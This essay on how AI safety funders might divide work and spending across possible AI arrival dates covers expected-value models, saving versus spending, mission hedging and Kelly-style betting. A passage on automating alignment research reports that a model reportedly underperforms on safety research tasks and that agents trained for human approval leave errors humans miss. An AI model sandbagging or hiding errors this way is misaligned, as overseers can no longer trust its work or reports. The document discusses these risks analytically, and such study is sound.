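Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor puts the chance of avoiding it at 76% for 2027. This estimate assumes an 85% chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage over every other country, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does, and a 10% chance that China gains one, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it does. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. For 2045, the estimated American coup risk falls to 7%, but China's chance of gaining a decisive advantage rises to 50%, which cancels the improvement. MacAskill reasons in much the same way, and this is the main explanation offered for why the middle date comes out best.

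However, that row explains little of the gap between 2027 and 2035. It raises Taylor's value by 5% and MacAskill's by 8%, while the rows on values and reflection together raise them by about 25% and 47%. Worries about concentrated power affect those rows too, since even a hundred people in charge might include nobody with good values. But these are the least certain numbers in the table. Taylor calls hers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 above 2035. Before calculating, they had expected later arrival to lead to better futures.

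MacAskill's estimates are between a third and a fifth of Taylor's, mostly because he thinks few people have values that would lead to a nearly ideal future. The difference matters for the choice between preventing a takeover and improving the future if none happens, because if that future is worth only 0.05 of what it could be, there is a great deal left to improve. It doesn't affect how a funder should divide work on preventing takeover between dates, since halving the stakes in every window leaves the split unchanged.

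### Where avoiding ruin and expected value disagree

With these values, a funder who minimises the chance of catastrophe and one who maximises expected value can make different choices. Suppose 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, and a grant could either cut the risk of takeover by 1.2 percentage points if AI arrives in 2027 or cut it by 1.0 point if AI arrives in 2035. Spending on 2027 reduces the overall risk more, by an average of 0.6 points rather than 0.5. But spending on 2035 has the higher expected value. On Taylor's values, the scores are 1.2 × 0.21 = 0.252 for 2027 and 1.0 × 0.27 = 0.270 for 2035. On MacAskill's, they are 0.053 and 0.068. For work on 2027 to have the higher expected value, it would have to reduce the risk by 29% more than work on 2035 on Taylor's figures, or by 54% more on MacAskill's.

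A funder might also count a permanent dictatorship, or a war from which civilisation never recovers, as ruin, but the two rules would still disagree. Taylor's first two rows give a 74% chance of avoiding them in 2027 and a 77% chance in 2035. The grant would then reduce the chance of ruin by 0.88 percentage points if AI arrives in 2027 and by 0.77 if it arrives in 2035, so ruin avoidance still favours 2027. The choice changes only when the funder includes the last two rows, which estimate how good the surviving futures are. A funder who thinks those guesses carry no information should treat the surviving futures as equally good, and both rules then favour 2027.

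The disagreement is also smaller when the funder can divide the money. If each doubling of effort removes 1.2 points of risk in 2027 and 1.0 in 2035, takeover risk is lowest with 55% of the money on 2027 and 45% on 2035. The best split is 48/52 under Taylor's values and 44/56 under MacAskill's. A change in the forecast can easily matter more than these differences in values. If the chance of the earlier date rises from 50% to 60%, the split that minimises takeover risk becomes 64/36, and even Taylor's becomes 58/42. If the funder must choose one date, Taylor's values favour 2027 once the chance of the earlier date reaches 52%.

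### Who should prepare for which date

MacAskill and Taylor don't estimate how much risk a given effort could remove, because they think that depends on who makes the effort. Effective altruism has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would give it two to six times its current resources. Governments and other donors would probably spend more by then too, leaving less for the safety community to do, and there may also be less danger to remove.

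Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably prepare for early arrival, when skilled people, not money, will be in short supply. Funders should focus on arrival closer to 2035, because projects that could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars take time to build. If AI then improves slowly enough, funders may also be able to hire large numbers of AI workers that people can still control. For work on improving the long-run future, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on later arrival, around 2045. A takeover is less likely then, so an improvement is more likely to matter, though Forethought can't tell whether larger improvements will be possible.

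The end of 2027 is now barely a year away, which makes it even harder to spend large sums on the 2027 case. But the note deliberately left out how likely each date is, and the forecasts of autumn 2026 made 2027 look much more likely. On Taylor's values, a funder who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should still prefer the 2035 case if the money would remove at least 1.6 times as much risk there as in the 2027 case. MacAskill's values lower that threshold to 1.3. A very large foundation may well meet these thresholds, but one that can hire a few good engineers this winter probably does not.

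Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* collects arguments for preparing for early arrival and for late arrival. Most of his reasons for preparing for early arrival concern productivity. If AI arrives soon, few people will have had a chance to work on its safety, so each of them contributes more, though this advantage from neglectedness shrinks as others join the same work. Predictability also helps, because work for a nearby date is less likely to miss its target. A third reason is option value, since people can turn to long-term plans if AI is slow to arrive, whereas a switch in the other direction may come too late. Option value raises productivity to the extent that early work stays useful, but it is mainly an argument about what to do first. Another reason concerns stakes, because people who think catastrophe unlikely overall may believe that most of the danger lies in unusually early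 arrival, where preparedness is therefore worth more.

Three arguments for focusing on late arrival also concern productivity. Many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. Some international agreements need a long series of steps, and movements grow by compounding. Extra money can't compress either into one year, so the productivity of work on them in the earliest window may be close to zero. A later American government may also be more willing to regulate AI than the Trump administration. Delaney suggests that the best futures are easier to reach with more time, which concerns stakes, but like Forethought he notes that China may lead by then. He adds that people who expect doom by default may want to bet on the later cases where success is more likely.

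Delaney finds the reasons for prioritizing early arrival slightly stronger and suggests acting on the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks arrival is 30% likely. In Kokotajlo's March distribution, that date was early 2029. Delaney admits that using a single date is very simplistic. He adds that people at leading AI companies should plan for earlier dates and high-school students for later ones, even if they all agree on the forecast.

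### A factor of three

*Timelines to what?*, a post in the newsletter of the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), quantifies the case for early work. It considers when the most important decisions about AI will be made, which may be years after AI reaches a given ability. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had endorsed a rough distribution of 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The post multiplies the first share by 3 to reflect higher leverage and the last by 1/3, then rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

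The post applies these estimates to someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy from January 2027, which would make each later year of work 40% more effective until 2036. Before adjusting for leverage, starting work immediately yields 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance, and taking the degree yields 1.4 × 45 = 63. After the adjustment, starting immediately yields 87 and taking the degree yields about 60, so skipping the degree is better.

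The factor of three is weakly supported. It comes from an internal 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and the post says the numbers may be totally wrong. But if it is even roughly right as a measure of risk reduction, it outweighs the difference between Forethought's estimates of the stakes, because three times the risk reduction at stakes of 0.21 is worth 2.3 times as much as the ordinary reduction at 0.27.

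How a funder should divide the budget also depends on whether the leverage factor measures productivity or stakes. According to the post, Greenblatt gives early cases more leverage because they are more neglected and easier to target, and both reasons concern productivity. If returns are logarithmic and nobody else has prepared, productivity doesn't affect the best split, and the budget should follow the original 15/25/20/40. If the factor measured stakes, the split would be 44/24/19/13. The share for the years before 2029 could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 44% on the same estimates.

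### Research that AI agents could finish

All these comparisons assume that research needing a decade is worth little if AI arrives in two years, but *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that it may be worth a lot, because people can hand unfinished research to AI agents once the agents are good enough to continue it. The further humans have taken the research, the better they can tell the agents what to work on and recognise progress. Nesov had in mind subjects with little immediate use in today's systems, such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent reasons and chooses. One commenter agreed in part but thought short timelines still reduce the value of such research by a factor of about ten, because it takes time away from work on existing systems.

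The example of 2027 and 2035 shows how well the hand-over has to work. Suppose long-horizon research cuts takeover risk by 1.0 point if AI arrives in 2035, and by a fraction h of that if AI arrives in 2027 and agents have to finish the research. If the two dates are equally likely, the research prevents 0.5 + 0.5h points on average. Work for 2027 that has no later use prevents 0.6 points on average, so long-horizon research is better when h is above 0.2. The commenter's factor of ten puts h at 0.1, which is too low. For the hand-over to succeed, agents must become capable in time, someone with enough computing power must set them to work on the right agenda, and the results must be correct. If each of these conditions has an independent 50% chance of being met, h is about 0.13. At 60% each, it is about 0.22.

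The agents' technical ability is no longer much of an obstacle in mathematics. In spring 2026, David Demitri Africa tentatively estimated that AI would automate well-defined theoretical work 6 to 12 months later than machine learning experiments. By November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*).

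The AI safety startup Resolution provides a case closer to Nesov's proposal. Its agents translated a major theorem, the resolution of singularities, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem is part of the groundwork for a theory of how trained models generalise. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, a researcher and the agents wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. An agent then directed other agents to carry it out. They produced about 600,000 lines in roughly a week at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of the theory.

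Who controls the computing power also matters here. Commenters on Nesov's post disagreed about whether agents would take up research that the leaders of AI companies don't respect. Some thought the companies would keep their computing power for their own projects, while others expected outsiders to rent models good enough for that research. In Resolution's case, a startup got the work done for a price many foundations could pay. But if companies stop selling access to their best models as progress speeds up, outsiders could fall behind when the hand-over matters most.

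Agents have also improved at planning experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and 24 human experts direct the same coding agent on eight AI research problems. They compared the models with the best of at least two expert attempts at each problem. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models' advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which much of alignment research lacks.

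The most direct test of Nesov's idea gave a discouraging result, because AI agents did just as well without human ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to find training methods that reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score. For the seven faults on which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues then compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found that the human ideas made no difference.

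If that result holds more widely, unfinished human research adds little wherever agents can measure their own success. But the ideas in the experiment took at most eight hours to write, and all the agents could read the published literature, so the test is weak evidence of what an agenda developed over ten years would contribute. It does suggest that long-horizon research is most worth handing over where agents can't easily find the right direction themselves.

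Those are often the areas where their results are hardest to trust. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI to automate experiments before conceptual research, partly because conceptual research has no reliable signal of progress. When Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, the best model matched experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers, and most models did little better than chance. The test had only 92 pairs, so the exact gap between the best model and humans is uncertain, and agreement with experts doesn't prove a proposal is good.

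*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse problem, which arises even when agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones humans miss. Agents with the same training may also repeat one another's errors, which makes a large body of research look more reliable than it is. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover one only after deploying a dangerous system. We also can't assume that agents will make an honest effort, since Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

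The hand-over looks most promising for long-horizon research that people can turn into precise statements and then check. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is similarly optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and hopes it will help automate the rest. Resolution's plan is of this kind, and h could plausibly exceed 0.2 for similar projects. h is probably much lower for a philosophical account of what alignment should aim for. Cotton-Barratt suggests working now on deciding what agents should measure and aim at, because that work is hard to automate and makes the experiments agents can already run more useful.

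Much long-timeline work consists of training people and building institutions rather than doing research. An AI agent might finish a half-written proof in a week, but it can't give a student ten years of experience or make a new institution trusted by 2028. Nesov's argument therefore barely changes the estimated value of those projects on short timelines.

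## Spending now or keeping a reserve

A funder who has decided how much work to support for each arrival window still has to decide when to pay for it. Money meant for late arrival can stay invested until the forecasts are clearer. This reserve is less safe than a gambler's unstaked money, because the funder may lose the use of it if transformative AI arrives before the money is spent. Saving is therefore a bet that AI will arrive late.

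### Grants and stakes

Kelly betting assumes that the game has many rounds, that the gambler can reinvest, and that winnings come in the same currency as the stake. None of these assumptions fits AI safety well.

A foundation that sets its budget once a year and shares Ord's median of 2038 has about a dozen budget rounds left. If it accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast, it may have one or two. The rounds aren't independent, because a burst of AI progress changes the odds in all of them, and there may be no more rounds after transformative AI arrives.

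The funder can vary its grants from year to year, so it has some of the control that Kelly required. But a gambler in Kelly's game earns money only on what he bets, whereas the funder earns a return only on what it holds back, because grant money does not come back.

A successful grant lowers risk but returns no money for the funder to spend on the next grant. Grants that help an organisation grow are a partial exception. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, an essay for shareholders of AI companies who plan to donate some of their wealth, compares early grants to shares in a fast-growing company. An organisation that gets money now can hire people who later train others, and can build relationships with lawmakers that later donations couldn't quickly produce. Some grants do compound in this way, but the gains stay with the organisation, and the funder can't withdraw them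 to support something else.

A foundation also gets less value than a gambler does from money left at the end. That money would be worthless after a catastrophe, and if all goes well, the world may be so rich that one foundation's savings hardly matter.

### A two-period example

Suppose a funder has a budget of 1 and two periods in which to spend it. Transformative AI arrives at the end of the first period with probability h, and otherwise at the end of the second. The funder spends a share x now. Each dollar it saves grows to 1 + r dollars, which it spends in the second period if AI hasn't arrived. Preparedness is the logarithm of all spending so far, so early work still counts if AI is late. Expected preparedness is then

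h log x + (1 − h) log(x + (1 − x)(1 + r)).

A little more spending now adds preparedness at the rate h/x through the first term. It subtracts at the rate (1 − h)r/(1 + r − rx) through the second, because each dollar spent now gives up r dollars of growth. Setting the two rates equal gives

x = h(1 + r)/r,

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With a 30% chance of early arrival, the funder should spend 90% now if savings grow by half and 60% if they double. It should spend everything now if r is below h/(1 − h), which is about 0.43.

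A funder with linear returns has the same threshold, r = 0.43, but behaves very differently above it, saving the entire budget. The table also includes the more cautious funder with γ = 2.

| Growth of savings | Spent now, linear | Spent now, logarithmic | Spent now, γ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| 100% | 0% | 60% | 79% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 0% | 33% | 74% |

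Caution leads a funder of AI safety work to spend more early, rather than hold more cash as a cautious gambler would. The worst result is for AI to arrive when people have done little safety work, and only spending now protects against that. An extremely cautious funder would save nothing, however high the return on savings.

As r grows without limit, the logarithmic share approaches h, which gives the same split as Kelly's racetrack example, with 30% on the early horse and 70% on the late one. At lower returns the early share is higher, because money spent early also helps if AI arrives late.

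These figures assume that nobody else has done any work. If existing work already equals the funder's whole budget, the share to spend now under a logarithmic value function, with savings that double, falls from 60% to 20%, because the world would no longer be entirely unprepared if AI arrived early.

The threshold h/(1 − h) is the odds of early arrival. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If its arrival made savings useless, a funder with linear returns should save until then only if its money could grow by more than 54% in about a year at the lower probability, or 186% at the higher one, and few investors would count on either.

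The example is too simple because it lets a funder spend any amount at once without waste. Real organisations take time to hire people and find good projects, so a useful model has to limit how much a single year's spending can achieve.

### The Cook and Corlouer model

In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled the choice between spending now and keeping a reserve for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They imagined one funder who controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence goes well. The model maximises expected value and gives ruin no separate weight.

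The funder builds up two stocks. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers. Influence is the degree of control over how AI develops, through personal connections or through policy. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses filled in, and x_R and x_I for yearly spending on each, the stocks change at these rates:

- research R: x_R^0.3 − 0.03R
- influence I: c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

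Doubling the research budget therefore produces only 23% more new research a year, and doubling the influence budget 15% more new influence. Existing influence makes more influence easier to gain, but half of it fades within 2.8 years, while research fades much more slowly. The factor c falls as more groups compete for the attention of AI developers. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015 and might eventually buy as little as 2%. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% a year in the long run.

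Research and influence together determine preparedness, and each can partly replace the other. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while the world is badly unprepared, then quickly, then slowly again as success becomes nearly certain. If AI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. For every future date, the model multiplies the chance of success by the probability that AI arrives then, discounts the result by 2% a year, and adds up the results. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

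The table gives the approximate share of its money that the funder should have spent each year until 2030.

| Median arrival | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the field was spending at most 3% a year. The harm from spending too slowly depended heavily on timelines. Compared with a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the expected chance of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median.

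A harder problem calls for faster spending if AI is near and slower spending if it is far off, because a funder with decades left can save until it has enough money to spend at the level where each extra dollar makes the most difference.

The funder can also hold money for a last-minute warning, after which everyone knows when AI will arrive. Being able to spend 10% of the money during a six-month warning raised the expected chance of success by 36%, and spending 20% during a one-year warning raised it by 56%. These gains are large given that Cook and Corlouer expected money to be much less effective by then, with a doubled research budget adding only about 4% to new research. The possibility of a warning also increased the best rate of spending beforehand, so a reserve for emergencies is no reason to spend slowly now. Cook and Corlouer suspected that the extra money moved the funder closer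 to the steep part of the curve, where earlier work is worth more too.

### Wagers on early or late arrival

In the model, the best plan is sometimes to act as if AI will arrive at a less likely date. Cook and Corlouer found that betting on late arrival, by saving heavily despite a median arrival date of 2030, was best only under fairly special conditions. Success had to be very unlikely at first (0.1% in their example if AI arrived immediately) but achievable after a few decades of work. The discount rate also had to be low, and influence had to be either unimportant or not much more expensive later.

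The opposite bet is to spend quickly even though AI probably won't arrive until around 2050. This makes sense when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades fast or is about to become expensive. The second condition looks realistic now. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* estimated that AI safety advocates spent only about $10 million a year on influencing American policy, while major figures in the AI industry were announcing plans to spend more than $100 million opposing regulation. The essay also predicts that AI will become an issue that decides votes, after which donations will sway politicians less.

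The model's results depend on about 40 inputs, most of them guesses. Cook and Corlouer thought its biggest weakness was its treatment of research paid for by others, which matters most on long timelines. It also assumes that safety spending can't delay AI and that better AI doesn't make safety research easier. When they drew nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. They ran few simulations, but these rates are far below 35%. The case for very fast spending depends on confidence in short timelines, and a funder without that confidence should spend more slowly.

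### What has changed since 2022

The model's short-timeline case in 2022 had a 2030 median and a 25% chance of arrival by 2027. The AI Futures Project's November forecast is even shorter. Even a funder who gives that forecast only half weight should look mainly at the top row of the table.

The funder's wealth has changed even more. Over half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer attributed to effective altruists belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, and his share disappeared a month after the estimate they used. Most of the new money comes from Anthropic. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's stock market debut valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. This is 28 times the $4 billion set aside for AI safety in the model, though much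 of the $112 billion will surely go to other causes. When Cook and Corlouer multiplied the starting money by ten, the best rate of spending rose sharply.

Much of the new money isn't available yet. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), the next wave of grants depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has now gone public, but many of its employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. By one rough estimate, donors hold nearly $100 billion for AI safety, while nonprofits in the field spend about $1 billion a year. That would put the spending rate at around 1%, even lower than in 2022. Much of this reserve exists because donors can't sell their shares, not because they chose to keep a reserve based on AI timelines.

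Michael Dickens, who writes about investing and philanthropy, proposed a simpler rule for individual donors in *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*. If he knew when AI would make his money irrelevant, he would give the same amount every year until then. If he thinks the date is equally likely to be five or ten years away, he splits his savings equally between a five-year plan and a ten-year plan. He then gives 15% of the starting sum in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. If he uses a full probability distribution with a median of seven years, he gives around 20% in the first year and less each year after that.

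Dickens's earlier model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gave a recommended spending rate of only 5% a year when AI was a decade away. The new figure is higher partly because the rule requires equal yearly giving. He chose equal amounts because he wasn't sure whether early or late donations achieve more. That is a reasonable choice, but his uncertainty doesn't show that the amounts should be equal. He also left out investment returns, but at the rate he expected, about 5% a year, they would hardly change the answer.

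### Early work first, late work later

A commenter on Delaney's post about timelines turned the option-value argument into a rule that short-timeline work should come first and long-timeline work later, if there is still time.

Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving early, and a funder can pay for one project in each of two periods. One project is worth 10 points if AI arrives early, and the other is worth 10 if it arrives late. Paying for the early project first yields 3 + 7 = 10 points on average, because the funder can still pay for the late project if AI hasn't arrived. The reverse order yields only 7. The early project should go first whenever the chance of early arrival is above zero.

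This argument assumes that the late project loses nothing by waiting. Suppose instead that it loses a fraction L of its value if it starts late. Paying for the early project first then yields 3 + 7(1 − L), which is more than 7 only if L is below 3/7, or about 43%. This limit is h/(1 − h), which the return on savings also had to exceed in the two-period example. If h, the chance of early arrival, is 50% or more, the early project should go first even if delay makes the late one almost worthless.

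Some late projects lose far more than 43%. As Forethought noted, some work for long timelines suffers if it is delayed, and building a strong AI safety community in China will probably take many years. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money* gave the examples of growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. Donors can't make the crops grow faster. A literature review can wait. For a long project, a funder can often pay for a small start and postpone the expensive part. Hiring two people to begin the work in China may preserve most of its value at a fraction of the cost.

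Cook and Corlouer's second model separates resources that grow, such as skills and trust, from immediate work that soon goes out of date. With a 2030 median, the funder should convert 5% to 10% of its resources into immediate work each year. With a median of 2040 or 2050, that share is at most about 3%, and most resources should keep growing. Doing early work first is therefore sensible on short timelines, but on longer ones too much of it would use up the people and goodwill that later work needs.

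Waiting also gives donors time to learn. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* considered a dollar for a favourite project now equal in value to $1.70 for the same project a year later. But a better project might turn up in that year, so $1.40 they could give to any project would be worth the same as the $1.70. Being able to change their mind lowered the return they needed to justify waiting from 70% to 40%. The commenter made up these numbers, but the method is useful.

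Others replied that people in the field will know more next year largely because of work that donors pay for this year. A donor who waits benefits from that work only if someone else pays for it. If every donor waited, they would have more money a year later but know little more. It therefore makes sense to spend early on the research most likely to change how donors spend the rest of their money, such as independent tests of AI abilities.

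A reserve also has to stay flexible. One donor put much of their wealth into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that can give only to tax-deductible nonprofits. A year later, they thought the best opportunities were ones the account couldn't fund.

### Investing to be richer if AI comes early

Donors who use mission hedging buy assets that rise in value when the problem they want to solve gets worse, aiming to have their savings grow most when the money will be most useful. An AI safety donor would buy shares in AI companies, expecting them to rise sharply if AI advances faster than the market expects.

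Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 30% chance of advancing fast. A dollar in a broad fund grows to $1.50 either way. A dollar in an AI fund grows to $2.40 if AI is fast and $1.10 if it is slow, for an average of $1.49. If a dollar does twice as much good when AI is fast, the expected value, weighted by that good, is 1.95 for the broad fund and 2.21 for the AI fund, which is 13% higher. But if AI shares rise too late for anyone to spend the gains, money has no value in the fast case. The values are then 1.05 for the broad fund and 0.77 for the AI fund, which is more than a quarter lower.

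In 2022 Dickens compared mission hedging with a broadly diversified portfolio, using borrowed money to make the two equally volatile. The diversified portfolio usually did better, partly because shares may track AI progress poorly. Across American industries from 1973 to 2013, the correlation between an industry's revenue growth and its stock returns averaged only 0.21, and fell to 0.04 after he subtracted the overall market. Semiconductor stocks had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, barely higher than the S&P 500's 0.15.

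The other reason is volatility. The Kelly formula is useful here because investing has many rounds, the investor can reinvest, and gains come in money. If the market's standard deviation is 15% a year and an AI portfolio's is 30%, then in the small-bet approximation volatility lowers the market's annual growth by about 1.1 percentage points and the AI portfolio's by 4.5. For the hedge to make up the difference, money would have to be much more useful when AI progress is fast, and the shares would have to do very well in that case.

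Dickens was 70% confident that AI safety donors shouldn't use their next dollar for mission hedging. He made an exception for donors who can't borrow to invest, and he accepted that those who think the market underestimates AI might buy AI shares simply to make money. His data mostly predate the AI boom, and donors who ignored his advice did extremely well. A commenter suggested that AI funds might keep earning 50% to 100% a year. Dickens replied that past returns aren't a reason to expect similar ones in future, and that stocks with three to five excellent years have tended to lag the market afterwards.

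*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* raises the stronger objection that when AI shares do extremely well, timelines are probably short, and the field will wish it had already spent more. It starts from the same correlation as mission hedging but draws the opposite conclusion. Which is right depends on how much time donors will have between the rise in share prices and the arrival of transformative AI. Anthropic's listing is a real test. Its shares rose enormously as forecasts moved earlier, as a hedger would hope. But employees who can sell only next spring would have less than a year left if AI that can do all white-collar work arrived by the end of 2027. Dickens's statistical objections now look less important than this delay. Donors who want to hedge should choose shares they can sell at once.

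### Saving to buy AI labour

AI might also make money more effective if it is spent later. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that most philanthropic money should be spent during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI that does AI research improves itself very quickly. They think investors who take that possibility seriously could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100 before or during the explosion. AI that can replace human workers would then remove the hiring problems that keep organisations from growing. A foundation could buy thousands of researchers' worth of labour and direct it towards defences against biological weapons, information security or understanding how AI systems work. They argue that donors therefore shouldn't treat the arrival of such AI as a deadline for spending.

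According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money*, an August 2026 reply, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away about 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. The reply recommends 30% to 50%. In the two-period example, with savings that grow tenfold and logarithmic returns, a funder should spend 5% now only if the chance that its savings become useless is about 4.5%. Spending 30% to 50% corresponds to a chance of 27% to 45%. Existing work by others would justify saving somewhat more, but 5% is hard to defend for a funder that thinks there is a serious chance of catastrophe or of being shut out before it can spend the money.

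Cheaper AI labour doesn't change this result much. If each late dollar buys ten times as much research, the effect in the example is the same as another tenfold return. The logarithmic funder's early share falls from 1.11 times h to 1.01 times h, and it can never fall below h. With h at 30%, even free AI researchers wouldn't justify saving more than 70% unless returns diminished more slowly than the logarithm assumes, for example because AI labour allowed a foundation to grow enormously without running out of good projects. MacAskill thinks AI would have some of this effect, but he worries that large-scale giving may depend on learning from real-world results, which more thinking can't speed up.

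Other donors will be richer as well. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* gives the example of a donor who could supply half of all philanthropic funding by giving $1 billion this year. If the donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other donors are preparing to give may also have grown tenfold, and the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of the total. With logarithmic returns to each year's funding, the early gift is worth nearly 70 times as much as the later one. The example's total for this year is far too low for philanthropy as a whole, but the argument holds for AI safety, where many donors own the same few stocks.

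Zvi Mowshowitz objected that by the time the saver gives, either humanity will already have lost, or things will be going well and money will be plentiful. This overlooks the period in between, when the outcome is still open and money may buy a lot of research. One commenter defended MacAskill by citing his view that most futures in which humanity survives fall far short of the best. Donors might see how to steer towards the best ones only once the explosion has begun, which is a good reason for some of them to keep a reserve. But this doesn't reduce the chance that a catastrophe or a small group in power will make the reserve useless before they can use it.

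In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the best time for safety research during the explosion itself. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, the leading company would take 18 months from then to reach AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Gan takes the scenario's 75% chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project. A 12-month pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety, cuts that chance to 15%, and no later start does better. This remains true if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of early knowledge also loses its value as AI advances, the best start moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then improves the result by only about 3 percentage points.

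Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, likewise found that safety work should come early if it uses computing power that would otherwise go to customers, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the danger still ahead. Both models concern a company's computing power and rest on assumed risks. They start when AI can automate software engineering, so they don't rule out saving until then. But they suggest that a foundation with a reserve should spend it near the start of the explosion instead of waiting for the best AI researchers near the end. In April, Kokotajlo's median estimate for that start was mid-2028, and the evidence since then points to an earlier date.

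To be ready, a foundation would need projects, staff and agreements for computing power before then. MacAskill agrees that spending now to make later giving faster and more effective will often be the best use of money. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* replies that this is nearly the same as ordinary giving, since grants to young organisations give them time to build trust and learn what works. The two sides therefore disagree less about which projects to support than about how much money those projects can absorb before 2029. AI agents already do useful safety research at prices small organisations can afford, so donors can begin testing this now.

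Saving for years also gives donors time to change their minds about giving. Sataua (2026) reported before the listing, in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, that the pledge is voluntary and revocable. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that donors could irrevocably give their money to independent foundations with binding constitutions. That would protect the purpose of the reserve while leaving its trustees free to decide when to spend it.

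## When failure is the default: boldness against caution

Under the Kelly rule, a gambler bets nothing when every available bet loses on average. That suits a gambler who can walk away, but not one who needs more money than he has by morning. Some people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe think humanity is in a similar position to the second gambler, because they expect caution to fail. If they are right, avoiding ruin may require large bets.

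### Bold play in an unfavourable game

Shepp (2009) retells a problem that the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage solved. A gambler owes money to the mafia, who kill anyone who doesn't repay in full. The gambler has only part of the sum and can get the rest only at a casino. Dubins and Savage proved that the best strategy is "bold play", which means staking everything on each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

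Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, compares bold play with small, constant bets. Let p be the chance of winning an even-money bet and q = 1 − p the chance of losing it. A gambler who starts with x units and bets one unit at a time reaches a target of a units with probability

((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1).

In American roulette, a bet on red wins on 18 of the 38 numbers. Suppose a gambler has 50 units and needs 100. If each stake is 10 units, the formula still works with x and a measured in multiples of 10 units.

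| Stake on each spin | Chance of reaching 100 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 25 | 45% |
| 50 | 47% |

The casino keeps an average of 5.3% of everything the gambler stakes. Someone who bets one unit at a time makes about 940 bets before the game ends, so the casino takes nearly all of the 50 units. Someone who stakes all 50 at once pays that 5.3% only once. A Kelly bettor would stake nothing and keep the 50 units, but would have no chance of repaying the debt.

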